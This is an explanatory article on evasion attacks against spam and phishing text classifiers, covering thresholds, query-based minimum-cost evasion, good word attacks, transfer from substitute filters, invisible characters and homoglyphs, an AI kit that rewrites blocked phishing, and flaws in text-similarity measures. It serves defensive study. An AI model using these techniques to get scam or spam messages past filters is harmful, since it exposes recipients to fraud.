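# Evasion attacks on security text classifiers: small changes that preserve meaning and realism

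## Security text classifiers and how they are evaded

A security text classifier is a program that labels messages, for example as "spam" or "not spam". Email providers use these classifiers to catch spam and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money), and phone apps use them to catch scam texts. Gmail, YouTube and Google Play rely on them, according to Google (2023). People who send unwanted messages have a reason to alter them until the label changes. Many attacks in the research literature try to alter the message as little as possible, so that it gets past the classifier but still means the same to its recipient.

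The classifier is seldom the only barrier. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of defense for text messages. The phone operator's firewall inspects routing data and traffic volume, some operators also filter content, and apps on the phone combine content with blocklists and the sender's reputation. Rewording a message does not help if the sender's number is blocklisted. To test the content classifiers alone, Salman and colleagues sent their messages from a new SIM card with no history. Most research on text attacks likewise covers only the content classifier, not a whole mail or phone system.

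### From text to a label

Software first splits the message into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. It then turns the tokens into numbers, a step called vectorization. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compared two common ways of doing this. The older one, TF-IDF, gives each term a number that rises with how often the term occurs in the message and falls with how common it is across all messages. The paper's version kept 20,000 terms, all single words or two-word phrases. The newer one uses DistilBERT, a small neural language model, to represent each token as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. On ordinary email, the TF-IDF classifier was right 98.6% of the time and the DistilBERT classifier 99.0%.

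Vectorization strongly affects how easily a classifier can be evaded. A fixed word list has no entry for a word with one wrong letter, so the classifier's calculation leaves out the misspelled word. When Google replaced the vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier with one built to tolerate typos and similar manipulation, the spam detection rate improved by 38% and the false positive rate fell by 19.4%.

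The classifier next computes a score. In the TF-IDF system this is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the number for term i, and wᵢ is a weight that the classifier learned from labelled examples, positive for terms typical of phishing and negative for terms typical of legitimate mail. The sum starts from the constant b, and another formula converts it into a probability. A neural network instead passes the numbers through many layers, and no weight corresponds to a single word.

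Apache SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source mail filter, adds up rule scores in much the same way. Its documentation page *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes a spam email that matched six rules worth about 1.3 points in total. Half of that came from a rule that looks for "!!!" in the subject line. The mail system in the example flagged only messages scoring 9.0 or more, so the email went through.

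Someone has to choose that cut-off, called the threshold. The false positive rate is the percentage of legitimate messages that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the percentage of malicious messages that it misses. In the example in Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a filter flags 2 of 1,500 legitimate messages and misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages, so its false positive rate is 0.13% and its false negative rate is 3%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. SpamAssassin's default threshold is 5.0, which its documentation describes as quite aggressive, and it advises internet providers to use something like 8.0 or 10.0.

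Filter makers usually prefer missing some spam to losing legitimate email, which is much worse for most people, according to jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*. Apache weighted SpamAssassin's default scores to give roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. Filters don't always meet such targets. Debian's *stats-set1*, a results file packaged with SpamAssassin 4.0.2, records that the default threshold flagged 2.8% of legitimate mail and missed 13.9% of spam. A fair comparison of filters therefore holds one error rate fixed. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes a comparison that measured how much spam each filter missed when it misfiled 0.1% of legitimate mail.

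Products in use today differ widely on this trade-off. Salman and colleagues tested the commercial service OOPSpam, which scores texts from 0 to 6 and recommends flagging anything above 3. It flagged 0.5% of legitimate SMS messages but missed 69% of spam. Another service, Plino, missed 17% of spam but flagged 65% of legitimate messages, which would make it close to unusable as a phone filter. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) reports that large language models also often produce too many false positives when they work alone as classifiers.

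The threshold also determines how much an attacker has to lower a message's score. A message that scores 5.4 has to lose more than 0.4 points to get below a threshold of 5.0, but with a threshold of 8.0 it gets through unaltered.

### Evasion

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the classifier. A poisoning attack instead tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Researchers call the set of changes that an evasion attack makes to a text a perturbation.

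Spammers practised evasion before anybody studied it formally. In the early 2000s they misspelled incriminating words and added harmless ones to their emails, the latter now known as a good word attack. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a classifier based on a weighted sum while keeping the message readable. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the research field from that work and say that later papers wrongly date it from 2014, when image-recognition networks were found to have the same weakness. Attacks on neural text classifiers followed. *PhishSigma++* (2026), which presents a phishing detector, still includes a test of the good word attack, with legitimate text making up as much as 80% of a phishing email's body.

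In security tasks, unlike most text classification, an attacker usually benefits from only one kind of error. A phisher gains when a classifier labels a phishing email legitimate, but not when it labels a legitimate email phishing. (Someone might provoke false alarms to make a filter unusable, but Biggio and Roli treat that as a separate goal, an attack on availability.) An evaluation that doesn't separate the two kinds of error can mislead. Ahmed and Pourmoafi ran their two classifiers on 275 altered emails and found that accuracy fell to about 64% for both. However, most of the errors were on altered legitimate emails, which a phisher would have no reason to send. The TF-IDF system flagged 78 of these 112 emails as phishing, and DistilBERT flagged 85.

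The share of phishing emails that got through rose from about 1% on ordinary mail to 13% on altered emails for the TF-IDF system and 9% for DistilBERT. The increase is serious, but much smaller than the accuracy figure suggests. It may understate the danger, because the altered emails came from a collection published in 2023, before these two classifiers existed. An attacker who searched for one classifier's weaknesses would probably get more emails through.

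### What the attacker knows

How an attacker can carry out such a search depends on what they can find out about the classifier. At one extreme, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each input number changed slightly. In text, the changed numbers usually don't correspond to a real word. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that therefore chooses the dictionary word closest to the direction the gradient indicates. Spammers rarely have this much access to a commercial filter, but researchers assume it to test a classifier against the worst possible opponent, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks.

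An attacker who doesn't have the model may still be able to submit texts and see the output. In a score-based attack, the classifier returns a numerical score for each text. The attacker submits the original and a version with one word changed, and the difference between the two scores measures the effect of that change. In a hard-label attack, the classifier returns only the final label, which is far less informative. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.60. A score-based attacker can see that the change helped, while a hard-label attacker gets the answer "spam" both times. Some services fall in between. Two that Salman and colleagues tested return only whole-number scores, so small improvements may not show.

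The query budget is the number of texts an attacker may submit while searching, and hard-label attacks tend to need a larger one. Ahmed and Pourmoafi consider an attacker who cannot see scores the realistic case for phishing, and some evidence from crime supports their concern. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a kit that tests emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass. The kit needs only the filter's verdict to do this.

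Biggio and Roli describe how an attacker can attack a classifier without querying it. The attacker collects messages similar to those the target classifier learned from, trains a substitute classifier on them, and crafts the altered text to fool the substitute. If the altered text also fools the target, the attack has transferred. Transfer between text classifiers is unreliable and often works better in one direction than the other. Earlier research that Salman and colleagues cite found that differences in how the two classifiers split text into tokens affect transfer most, more than differences in network design. Biggio and Roli add that attackers always know something about the target. Anyone attacking a spam filter, for example, knows what it is for and roughly what its training messages looked like.

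The usual names for these situations are inconsistent. NIST calls both score-based and hard-label attacks "black-box", while Rosenberg and colleagues call score-based attacks "gray-box". Stating what each query returns is more useful than using either term.

### The parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divided attacks on text classifiers into four parts and built an open-source library that lets researchers swap each part independently. Their example uses the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" and a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

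| Part | What it specifies | In the film-review example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The output that counts as success | Any label other than the correct one, "positive" |
| Constraints | Conditions that the altered text must meet | The new word is close in meaning and the same part of speech, the whole sentence stays similar, and words such as "by" and "the" stay put |
| Permitted changes | The edits that the attack may try | Replace a word with a near-synonym |
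| Search method | The order in which the attack tries them | Rank the words by their influence on the score, then work down the list |

The classifier was initially 99% confident that the sentence was positive. The constraints allow changes to three words: "perfect", "performance" and "actor". For each word in its ranking, the attack looks up near-synonyms, discards those that break a constraint and submits the rest to the classifier. After the attack replaced only "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

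An attack on a spam filter only needs to change the label from "spam" to "not spam", and the constraints also change. For instance, Salman and colleagues did not allow changes to links, email addresses or phone numbers, which a recipient would use to respond. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) applies the same library to phishing classifiers.

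Separating an attack into its parts makes it easier to see why one attack succeeds more often than another. Of the sixteen published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt, half use the same basic search method, which ranks words by influence and changes them one at a time. An attack may have a higher success rate because its search method is better, or only because its constraints are looser.

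### Why closeness needs a definition in text

Research on images could use fairly simple constraints. An image is a grid of numbers, and a program can shift every one of them by an amount too small for anyone to notice, but the shifts add up. In a weighted sum like the one above, moving each of n inputs by a small amount ε in the most damaging direction changes the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). With 10,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, the score moves by 5 points. A limit on ε is a workable definition of "small", and the altered picture looks the same to a person.

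It is hard to define a small change to a text, because words can't be varied gradually. No word lies halfway between "now" and "not", and replacing "now" with "not" in "The shop is now open" changes one letter but reverses the meaning. "The film was long" and "The movie was long" mean the same, though "film" and "movie" are spelled very differently. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the same difficulty for malicious software, where it is unclear whether replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file is a small change. Converting the text into numbers doesn't solve the problem, because two texts with the same meaning may not have similar numbers, as *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) points out.

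Because of how computers store characters, an attacker can make some changes that a reader cannot see. Some characters are invisible on the screen, and Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report them in phishing emails. Others, called homoglyphs, look the same as an ordinary letter but have a different code. Salman and colleagues found that both kinds reach a phone intact. When an attacker changes the wording or spelling instead, a reader can see the change, and the attacker has to rely on the reader not minding it. Counting letters puts the two shop sentences closer together than the two film sentences, while a good measure of meaning would do the reverse. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure before "the smallest change" to a message has a definite meaning.

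## The smallest change that flips a decision

A spammer usually starts with a message they would like to send. Every word they delete, misspell or add makes it slightly less effective, and some changes do more damage than others. A sales email without the product's name, for example, loses most of its value. The minimum-distance problem is to find the text that the filter accepts with the smallest loss of effectiveness compared with the original message.

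### Defining the minimum

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) solved a version of this problem for an attacker who knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek thought that assumption unrealistic. In their paper *Adversarial Learning* (2005), the attacker can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks, a hard-label attack.

They describe a message by its features, x₁ to xₙ. In a spam filter, a feature usually records whether a particular word is present. If x* is the message the attacker would ideally send, a cost function a(x) measures how much worse it is to send x instead. Lowd and Meek's linear cost function adds up the changes:

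a(x) = c₁|x₁ − x₁*| + c₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + cₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

Here cᵢ is the weight given to changing feature i by one unit. A uniform cost function sets every weight to 1, so with yes/no features the cost is the number of words added or removed. The minimal adversarial cost of a filter is the lowest a(x) among the messages it accepts. Finding that minimum may be too hard, so Lowd and Meek also consider solutions within a factor k of it. If getting past the filter takes at least ten word changes and k is 2, any accepted message with twenty or fewer changes qualifies.

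A small example shows why the exact minimum can be hard to find. A message scores 1.5 points over the threshold, and the attacker can make four changes:

| Change | Points removed | Cost | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 1.0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Delete B | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Add C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Add D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

No single change is enough to flip the decision. Deleting B and adding C lowers the score by 1.6 points with a total change of size 3, and no smaller change works. An attacker who always picked the change with the largest score reduction for its size would add C, then D, then delete B, for a total of 4. They would have to recheck their earlier changes to notice that D was no longer needed.

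Four possible changes give only 16 combinations to check, but each additional change doubles that number. Dalvi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also showed that an attacker can find an approximate answer by rounding the filter's weights to whole numbers and using dynamic programming. Finer rounding makes the answer as accurate as the attacker wants.

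Researchers still use the minimum cost to grade detectors. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) computes a "minimal evasion cost" for each phishing example by trying combinations of changes in order of total cost, until the detector accepts the altered example or the budget runs out. In the example above, this search would try C and D alone (cost 1 each), then B alone and C with D (cost 2 each), before succeeding with B and C at cost 3.

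### Finding it by trial and error

Lowd and Meek's attacker knows the costs in such a table but not the points. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and another that it accepts, then changes the first into the second one feature at a time, submitting each version. At some step the label has to flip, and the messages just before and after that step differ in a single feature. Lowd and Meek call this pair a sign witness because it shows whether the feature's weight is positive or negative. If the filter blocks the version with a certain word and accepts the version without it, the word's weight is positive. Finding a first witness takes at most n queries.

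The next step depends on the kind of feature. When features are continuous, the attacker can change each one by any amount. The attacker uses the witness to find a message right beside the filter's boundary, then moves it one unit away from the boundary along the witness feature. From there, they change each of the other features separately, by increasing amounts, until the label flips. A feature with a large weight flips the label after a small change, so the amount needed gives the feature's weight relative to the witness feature's.

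An attacker who knows the weights can minimize the cost by putting the whole change into the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. In the example this is C. If the attacker could add C in any amount, 1.67 units would remove the 1.5 points at a cost of 1.67, a little over half of what B and C cost together. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any ε above zero, an attacker can get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost against any linear filter of this kind with a polynomial number of queries. This means that the number of queries grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem and doesn't double with each added feature.

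A word in a real message is normally either present or absent, and with yes/no features like these, an attacker can't always find out whether a word matters. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 11, and four words are worth 3, 5, 8 and 0.5 points. The last word changes the decision only for a message that scores exactly 11 without it, which is the one containing the words worth 3 and 8. If the threshold were 12, no combination of the first three words would reach it exactly, so the last word would never matter. Deciding whether some of a long list of numbers add up to a given total is a classic NP-complete problem (the hardest kind among problems whose solutions are easy to check). Lowd and Meek used this to prove that deciding whether a word matters is also NP-complete.

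The attacker can do without that knowledge if every change counts equally. Lowd and Meek's method starts from the accepted message and lists all the ways in which it differs from the ideal one. The attacker then tries to shorten the list by undoing an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with one new one. Each success shortens the list by one. When neither move works, the number of changes is at most twice the minimum.

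This follows from an averaging argument. Let R be the number of points the message has to lose, and suppose the smallest solution makes m changes. At least one of those changes must remove R/m points or more. Now suppose the attacker's current message has more than 2m changes, and undoing any one of them would bring the total removed below R. Then any 2m of these changes remove less than R points in total, so if they are split into m pairs, at least one pair removes less than R/m. The attacker can replace that pair with the strong change from the smallest solution, so the method can't finish while the message has more than 2m changes. (The full proof also handles changes that the two messages have in common.) The argument requires all changes to have the same cost. With costs like those of A to D, replacing two low-cost changes with one high-cost change could increase the total cost.

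### The test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. Both filters compute a weighted sum over almost 290,000 yes/no features. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter fits all the weights together. The simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists, and the size of an attack was the number of words changed. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

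| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
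| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The solutions were much closer to the smallest possible change than the theorem guarantees. Even the worst was only 1.5 times the minimum, while the theorem allows up to 2 times. The minimum itself was sometimes large, and one run against the naive Bayes filter ended with 761 changed words.

These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no sign witness and so could not start the attack. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because the attacker could swap only words in the body of the email and other features decided the label. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from a different pair of messages would usually solve this.

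The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. Nine thousand test emails is a lot of work to disguise a single message, and the largest run took almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze rather than to save queries.

### Good word attacks

A spammer who sends millions of messages would rather have one list of words that helps all of them get past a filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for such lists using the same kinds of filter. They trained the filters on Hotmail messages from before May 2004 and tested them on messages from the first eight days of that month. A good word attack only adds words, so the original text stays intact.

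To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 point over the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

They first considered attackers who get no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam to both filters, on average, because spammers were already padding their messages with random words and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Common English words helped, but an attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The best lists contained words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. An attacker needed about 112 words chosen by comparing news articles with spam to beat the naive Bayes filter, and about 149 words from online discussion groups to beat the maximum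 entropy filter. However, each source was the worst of the four sources for the other filter, and an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which to use.

Feedback made the attack far more efficient. The attacker finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and keeps each word that gets it accepted. With lists built this way, the attacker needed 59 words against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy, after 3,000 to 4,300 queries. A more elaborate search for the strongest words reduced these numbers to 29 and 9 but took more than 60,000 queries. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

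The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to attack in this way because it relied on some very large weights. Adding its strongest good word moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

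Frequent retraining was the only defense Lowd and Meek found effective. They added up to 100 words to each spam message, drawn from lists of 1,000. The original naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam than it had before the attack, depending on the list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After being retrained on other messages altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, sometimes slightly more. But the simulated spammer kept using the old list, whereas a real spammer could search for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can adapt faster.

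### Minimum distance or maximum confidence

Retraining works so well partly because a minimum-distance attack leaves almost no margin. In the example, changes B and C bring the message's score 0.1 points below the threshold. If retraining shrinks C's effect from 0.9 to 0.7, the two changes remove only 1.4 points and the filter blocks the message again. A message with all four changes, a total distance of 9, would still get through, 1.3 points below the threshold.

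That attacker was solving a different problem. A maximum-confidence attack limits how much the text can change, then looks for the version that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence. Against a spam filter, that is the version with the lowest score. For each limit at which the best choice changes, the table shows the best choice with C's original effect and what happens to the same message after retraining.

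| Limit on cost | Best changes | Points below the threshold | After C's effect shrinks to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B, C | 0.1 | Blocked, 0.1 over |
| 4 | B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.3 below |
| 7 | A, C, D | 0.8 | 0.6 below |
| 8 | A, B, C | 1.1 | 0.9 below |
| 9 | A, B, C, D | 1.5 | 1.3 below |

According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about evasion attacks is that they should change the input as little as possible. They trace it to image research from 2014 that looked for the smallest change that makes a neural network misclassify a picture. The researchers wanted to understand how unstable such networks are, and minimum-distance attacks suit that purpose, which Biggio and Roli call sensitivity analysis. But a spammer who can make a few more changes has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. To assess security, Biggio and Roli recommend maximum-confidence attacks under increasing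 limits on how much the attacker can change. Plotting the share of attacks that succeed at each limit gives a security evaluation curve. The curve can show that the more accurate of two classifiers is also the more fragile.

Their distinction matters less if the filter never changes and the search is exact. A message can then get through within a limit of 4 exactly when the smallest change it needs is 4 or less, so a full list of these smallest changes gives the same curve. Their average does not, because it hides the messages that are easiest to disguise. The two approaches also give different results when the search is imperfect, or when the attacker develops the message against a somewhat different filter from the one it will face. Biggio and Roli point to defenses for neural networks that seemed to work against minimally altered inputs but then failed against high-confidence attacks.

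A different filter is exactly what an attacker faces when they cannot query the target and have to practise on a substitute. The example works the same way if 0.9 is C's effect in the substitute and 0.7 its effect in the real filter. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyzed how much of an attack's effect survives the move. For small changes, and measuring distance in the ordinary geometric way, they found that

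effect on the target = ε × G × cos θ

Here ε is the size of the change, G is the size of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the gradients of the substitute and the target. If both gradients are the same size and θ is 60 degrees, the change lowers the target's score by half as much as the substitute's, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A message that has to lose 1.5 points on the target must then lose 3.0 on the substitute. A minimum-distance attack would stop after losing 1.5 points on the substitute, so it would fail against the target.

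Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler substitutes usually work better. A complex model's score can vary a lot with the particular messages in its training set, so a weakness found in it may not exist in the target. Maximum-confidence attacks on text have less support from evidence than from theory. Demontis and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that these attacks transfer better, and used only such attacks in their own evasion tests, which were on handwritten digits and Android apps.

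In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the attacker alters a message only if getting it through is worth more than the changes cost. If success is worth 6, the attacker won't make all four changes, which cost 9, however safe the margin. B, C and D together cost 4 and still get the message past the retrained filter. An attacker who expects the filter to change but needs a usable message would probably choose a set like this, between the smallest change that works and all four.

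### Other filters and the number of queries

All of these attacks exploit the fact that a linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message. Compression-based filters don't have this weakness, because the effect of an added word depends on where it appears. They use two statistical models, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, which predict each character from the characters before it. The filter assigns a message to the class whose model predicts it better and would therefore compress it into less space.

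In *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (2015), Burago and Lowd found that compression-based spam filters are easy to evade. They assumed that the attacker has a collection of emails similar to the filter's training data. Their most successful method learns which character sequences distinguish texts that get a spam message accepted when added to its end from texts that don't. It then generates characters and appends them until the filter accepts the message. On a public collection of 6,046 emails, every detected spam message eventually got through. With models that look back three characters, messages had to grow by a median of 8% and an average of 11%. Imitating legitimate mail required a median increase of 70%. However, the added text was mostly gibberish, which a reader would notice.

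*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies how many queries an attacker needs when the filter's boundary isn't flat. It extends Lowd and Meek's theory to a much larger family of filters. If each message is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, these filters divide the space into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The family includes linear filters and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere around normal messages.

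If the region of blocked messages is convex and costs are linear, an attacker can approximate the minimum cost of evasion without working out the shape of the boundary, which in general would take exponentially many queries. The attacker picks a trial cost C and submits 2n messages, where n is the number of features. Each message raises or lowers a single feature by an amount that costs C. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every other message that costs C or less, so the minimum must be higher. If one gets through, the minimum is C or lower. The attacker repeats this with new trial costs to narrow the range. Starting from bounds that differ by a factor of 16, five rounds bring the answer to within 10% of the minimum, which for 1,000 features means at most 10,000 queries. A refined version needs fewer queries, close to the fewest any method could use.

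Small differences in the assumptions can make the problem much harder. If the size of a change is measured by straight-line distance, the attacker may need exponentially many queries. If the accepted messages, rather than the blocked ones, form the convex region, the best method listed in *Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues) needs on the order of n⁵ queries for n features. Theorists count that as efficient, but for 1,000 features it means about a million billion emails.

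In the theory, the attacker can also submit any combination of feature values, although Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that some correspond to no possible email. They also left open what happens when a filter answers partly at random or retrains during the attack. In 2010 the only known guarantee outside the convex family was Lowd and Meek's factor of 2 for yes/no features. Neural classifiers generally fall outside the convex family too, and practical label-only attacks on them search without such guarantees.

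Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derived a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to do about as well as someone who has the whole model. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, which is roughly how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who knows only how the classifier was trained. Classifiers trained with some methods may therefore be harder to attack by querying than equally accurate classifiers trained with others.

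The number of queries alone doesn't show how much risk an attacker takes. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that in security systems a blocked query can lead to rate limits, blocklisting or human review, while an accepted one attracts little attention. The paper describes newer attacks that cut the number of blocked queries to a few hundred and argues that even this is enough to alert a defender. By that standard, Nelson and colleagues' method is very conspicuous. Each of its rounds ends as soon as one message gets through, so in the example with 1,000 features the filter would accept at most five of up to 10,000 queries and block the rest.

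## How closeness between two texts is measured

Lowd and Meek measured an attack by the number of words it added or removed, which suits a filter that only records which words are present. Attacks on neural classifiers also misspell words, swap them for synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. To keep the altered text close to the original, researchers count changes to the wording, estimate the change in meaning, or check only that the text still reads like normal English.

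These measures often give different results. Changing "The meeting is now on Tuesday" to "The meeting is not on Tuesday" replaces one letter but reverses the meaning. Rewriting the original as "We have moved the meeting to Tuesday" changes most of the wording but keeps the meaning.

### Counting changes to the wording

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program can build it up one character at a time. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other, then

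d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + s

Here s is 0 if character i of the first text matches character j of the second, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so dividing by that length gives a normalized distance between 0 and 1.

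The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changed. Replacing "now" with "not" in a six-word text changes one word in six, or 17%. The rate makes sense for attacks that swap words one for one, but a rephrased sentence has no fixed pairing of old and new words.

Other measures count the word sequences that two texts share. The best known is BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation. For each length n, it takes the share pₙ of the altered text's n-word sequences that also occur in the original. Using single words and pairs,

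BLEU = B × √(p₁ × p₂)

where B is 1 unless the altered text is shorter than the original, in which case it is a penalty below 1. The standard version goes up to sequences of four words. Two relatives are chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms. All three normally range from 0 to 1. They are cheap to compute, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that such measures agree with human judgment less well than measures based on neural networks. A simpler relative, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that both texts contain by the number that appear in either.

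| Measure | "The meeting is not on Tuesday" | "We have moved the meeting to Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 | 21 |
| Normalized edit distance | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| BLEU (single words and pairs) | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Jaccard index | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Every row puts the sentence with the opposite meaning closer to the original.

### Comparing words by their vectors

Measures of meaning first turn the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

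cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. An attack that swaps words can require a minimum cosine between the vectors of the original word and its replacement.

Ordinary word vectors don't separate antonyms well because they are learned by predicting a word from the words around it, or the reverse. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. "Good" and "bad" can both complete "The film was so …", and Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) explain in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that this training places antonyms as close together as synonyms. An attack that chose replacements from a word's nearest neighbors could easily reverse a review's meaning.

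Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced counter-fitted vectors in 2016 to solve this problem. Their method adjusts existing vectors, using lists of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart while mostly preserving the rest of the arrangement. Many word-swapping attacks now take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors. But each spelling still has only one vector, whatever it means in a particular sentence. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives the example of a customer review about importing cables from "the us and china", which an attack changed to "the us and porcelain".

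### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector. The cosine between two texts' vectors gives an estimate of their semantic similarity. Scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use, have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. A version of the language model BERT trained specifically to judge similarity reaches 0.87. BERTScore compares the vectors of individual tokens. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the cosines, in both directions.

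A similarity measure can agree well with people on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of change, especially negation. According to Herel and colleagues, sentence encoders inherit the antonym problem because much of their training also consists of predicting text from its context. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than when "bad" is replaced with "tasty". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses an encoder called SONAR to compare two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 after one of them is negated.

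Better encoders have reduced the problem but not removed it. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared nine recent encoders on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight rated the headline as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated almost identical, and the ninth gave both the same score. In a larger test, eight encoders correctly distinguished a paraphrase from a negation 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

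Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, shows that a fixed threshold can fail badly in practice. Frias tested a check inside an AI system that is supposed to flag a rewritten instruction when its meaning differs from the original. The check flags rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60, and it missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one instruction left a similarity of 0.96. The check was even worse at ranking changes of quantity, or of "must" to "should", than at ranking negations.

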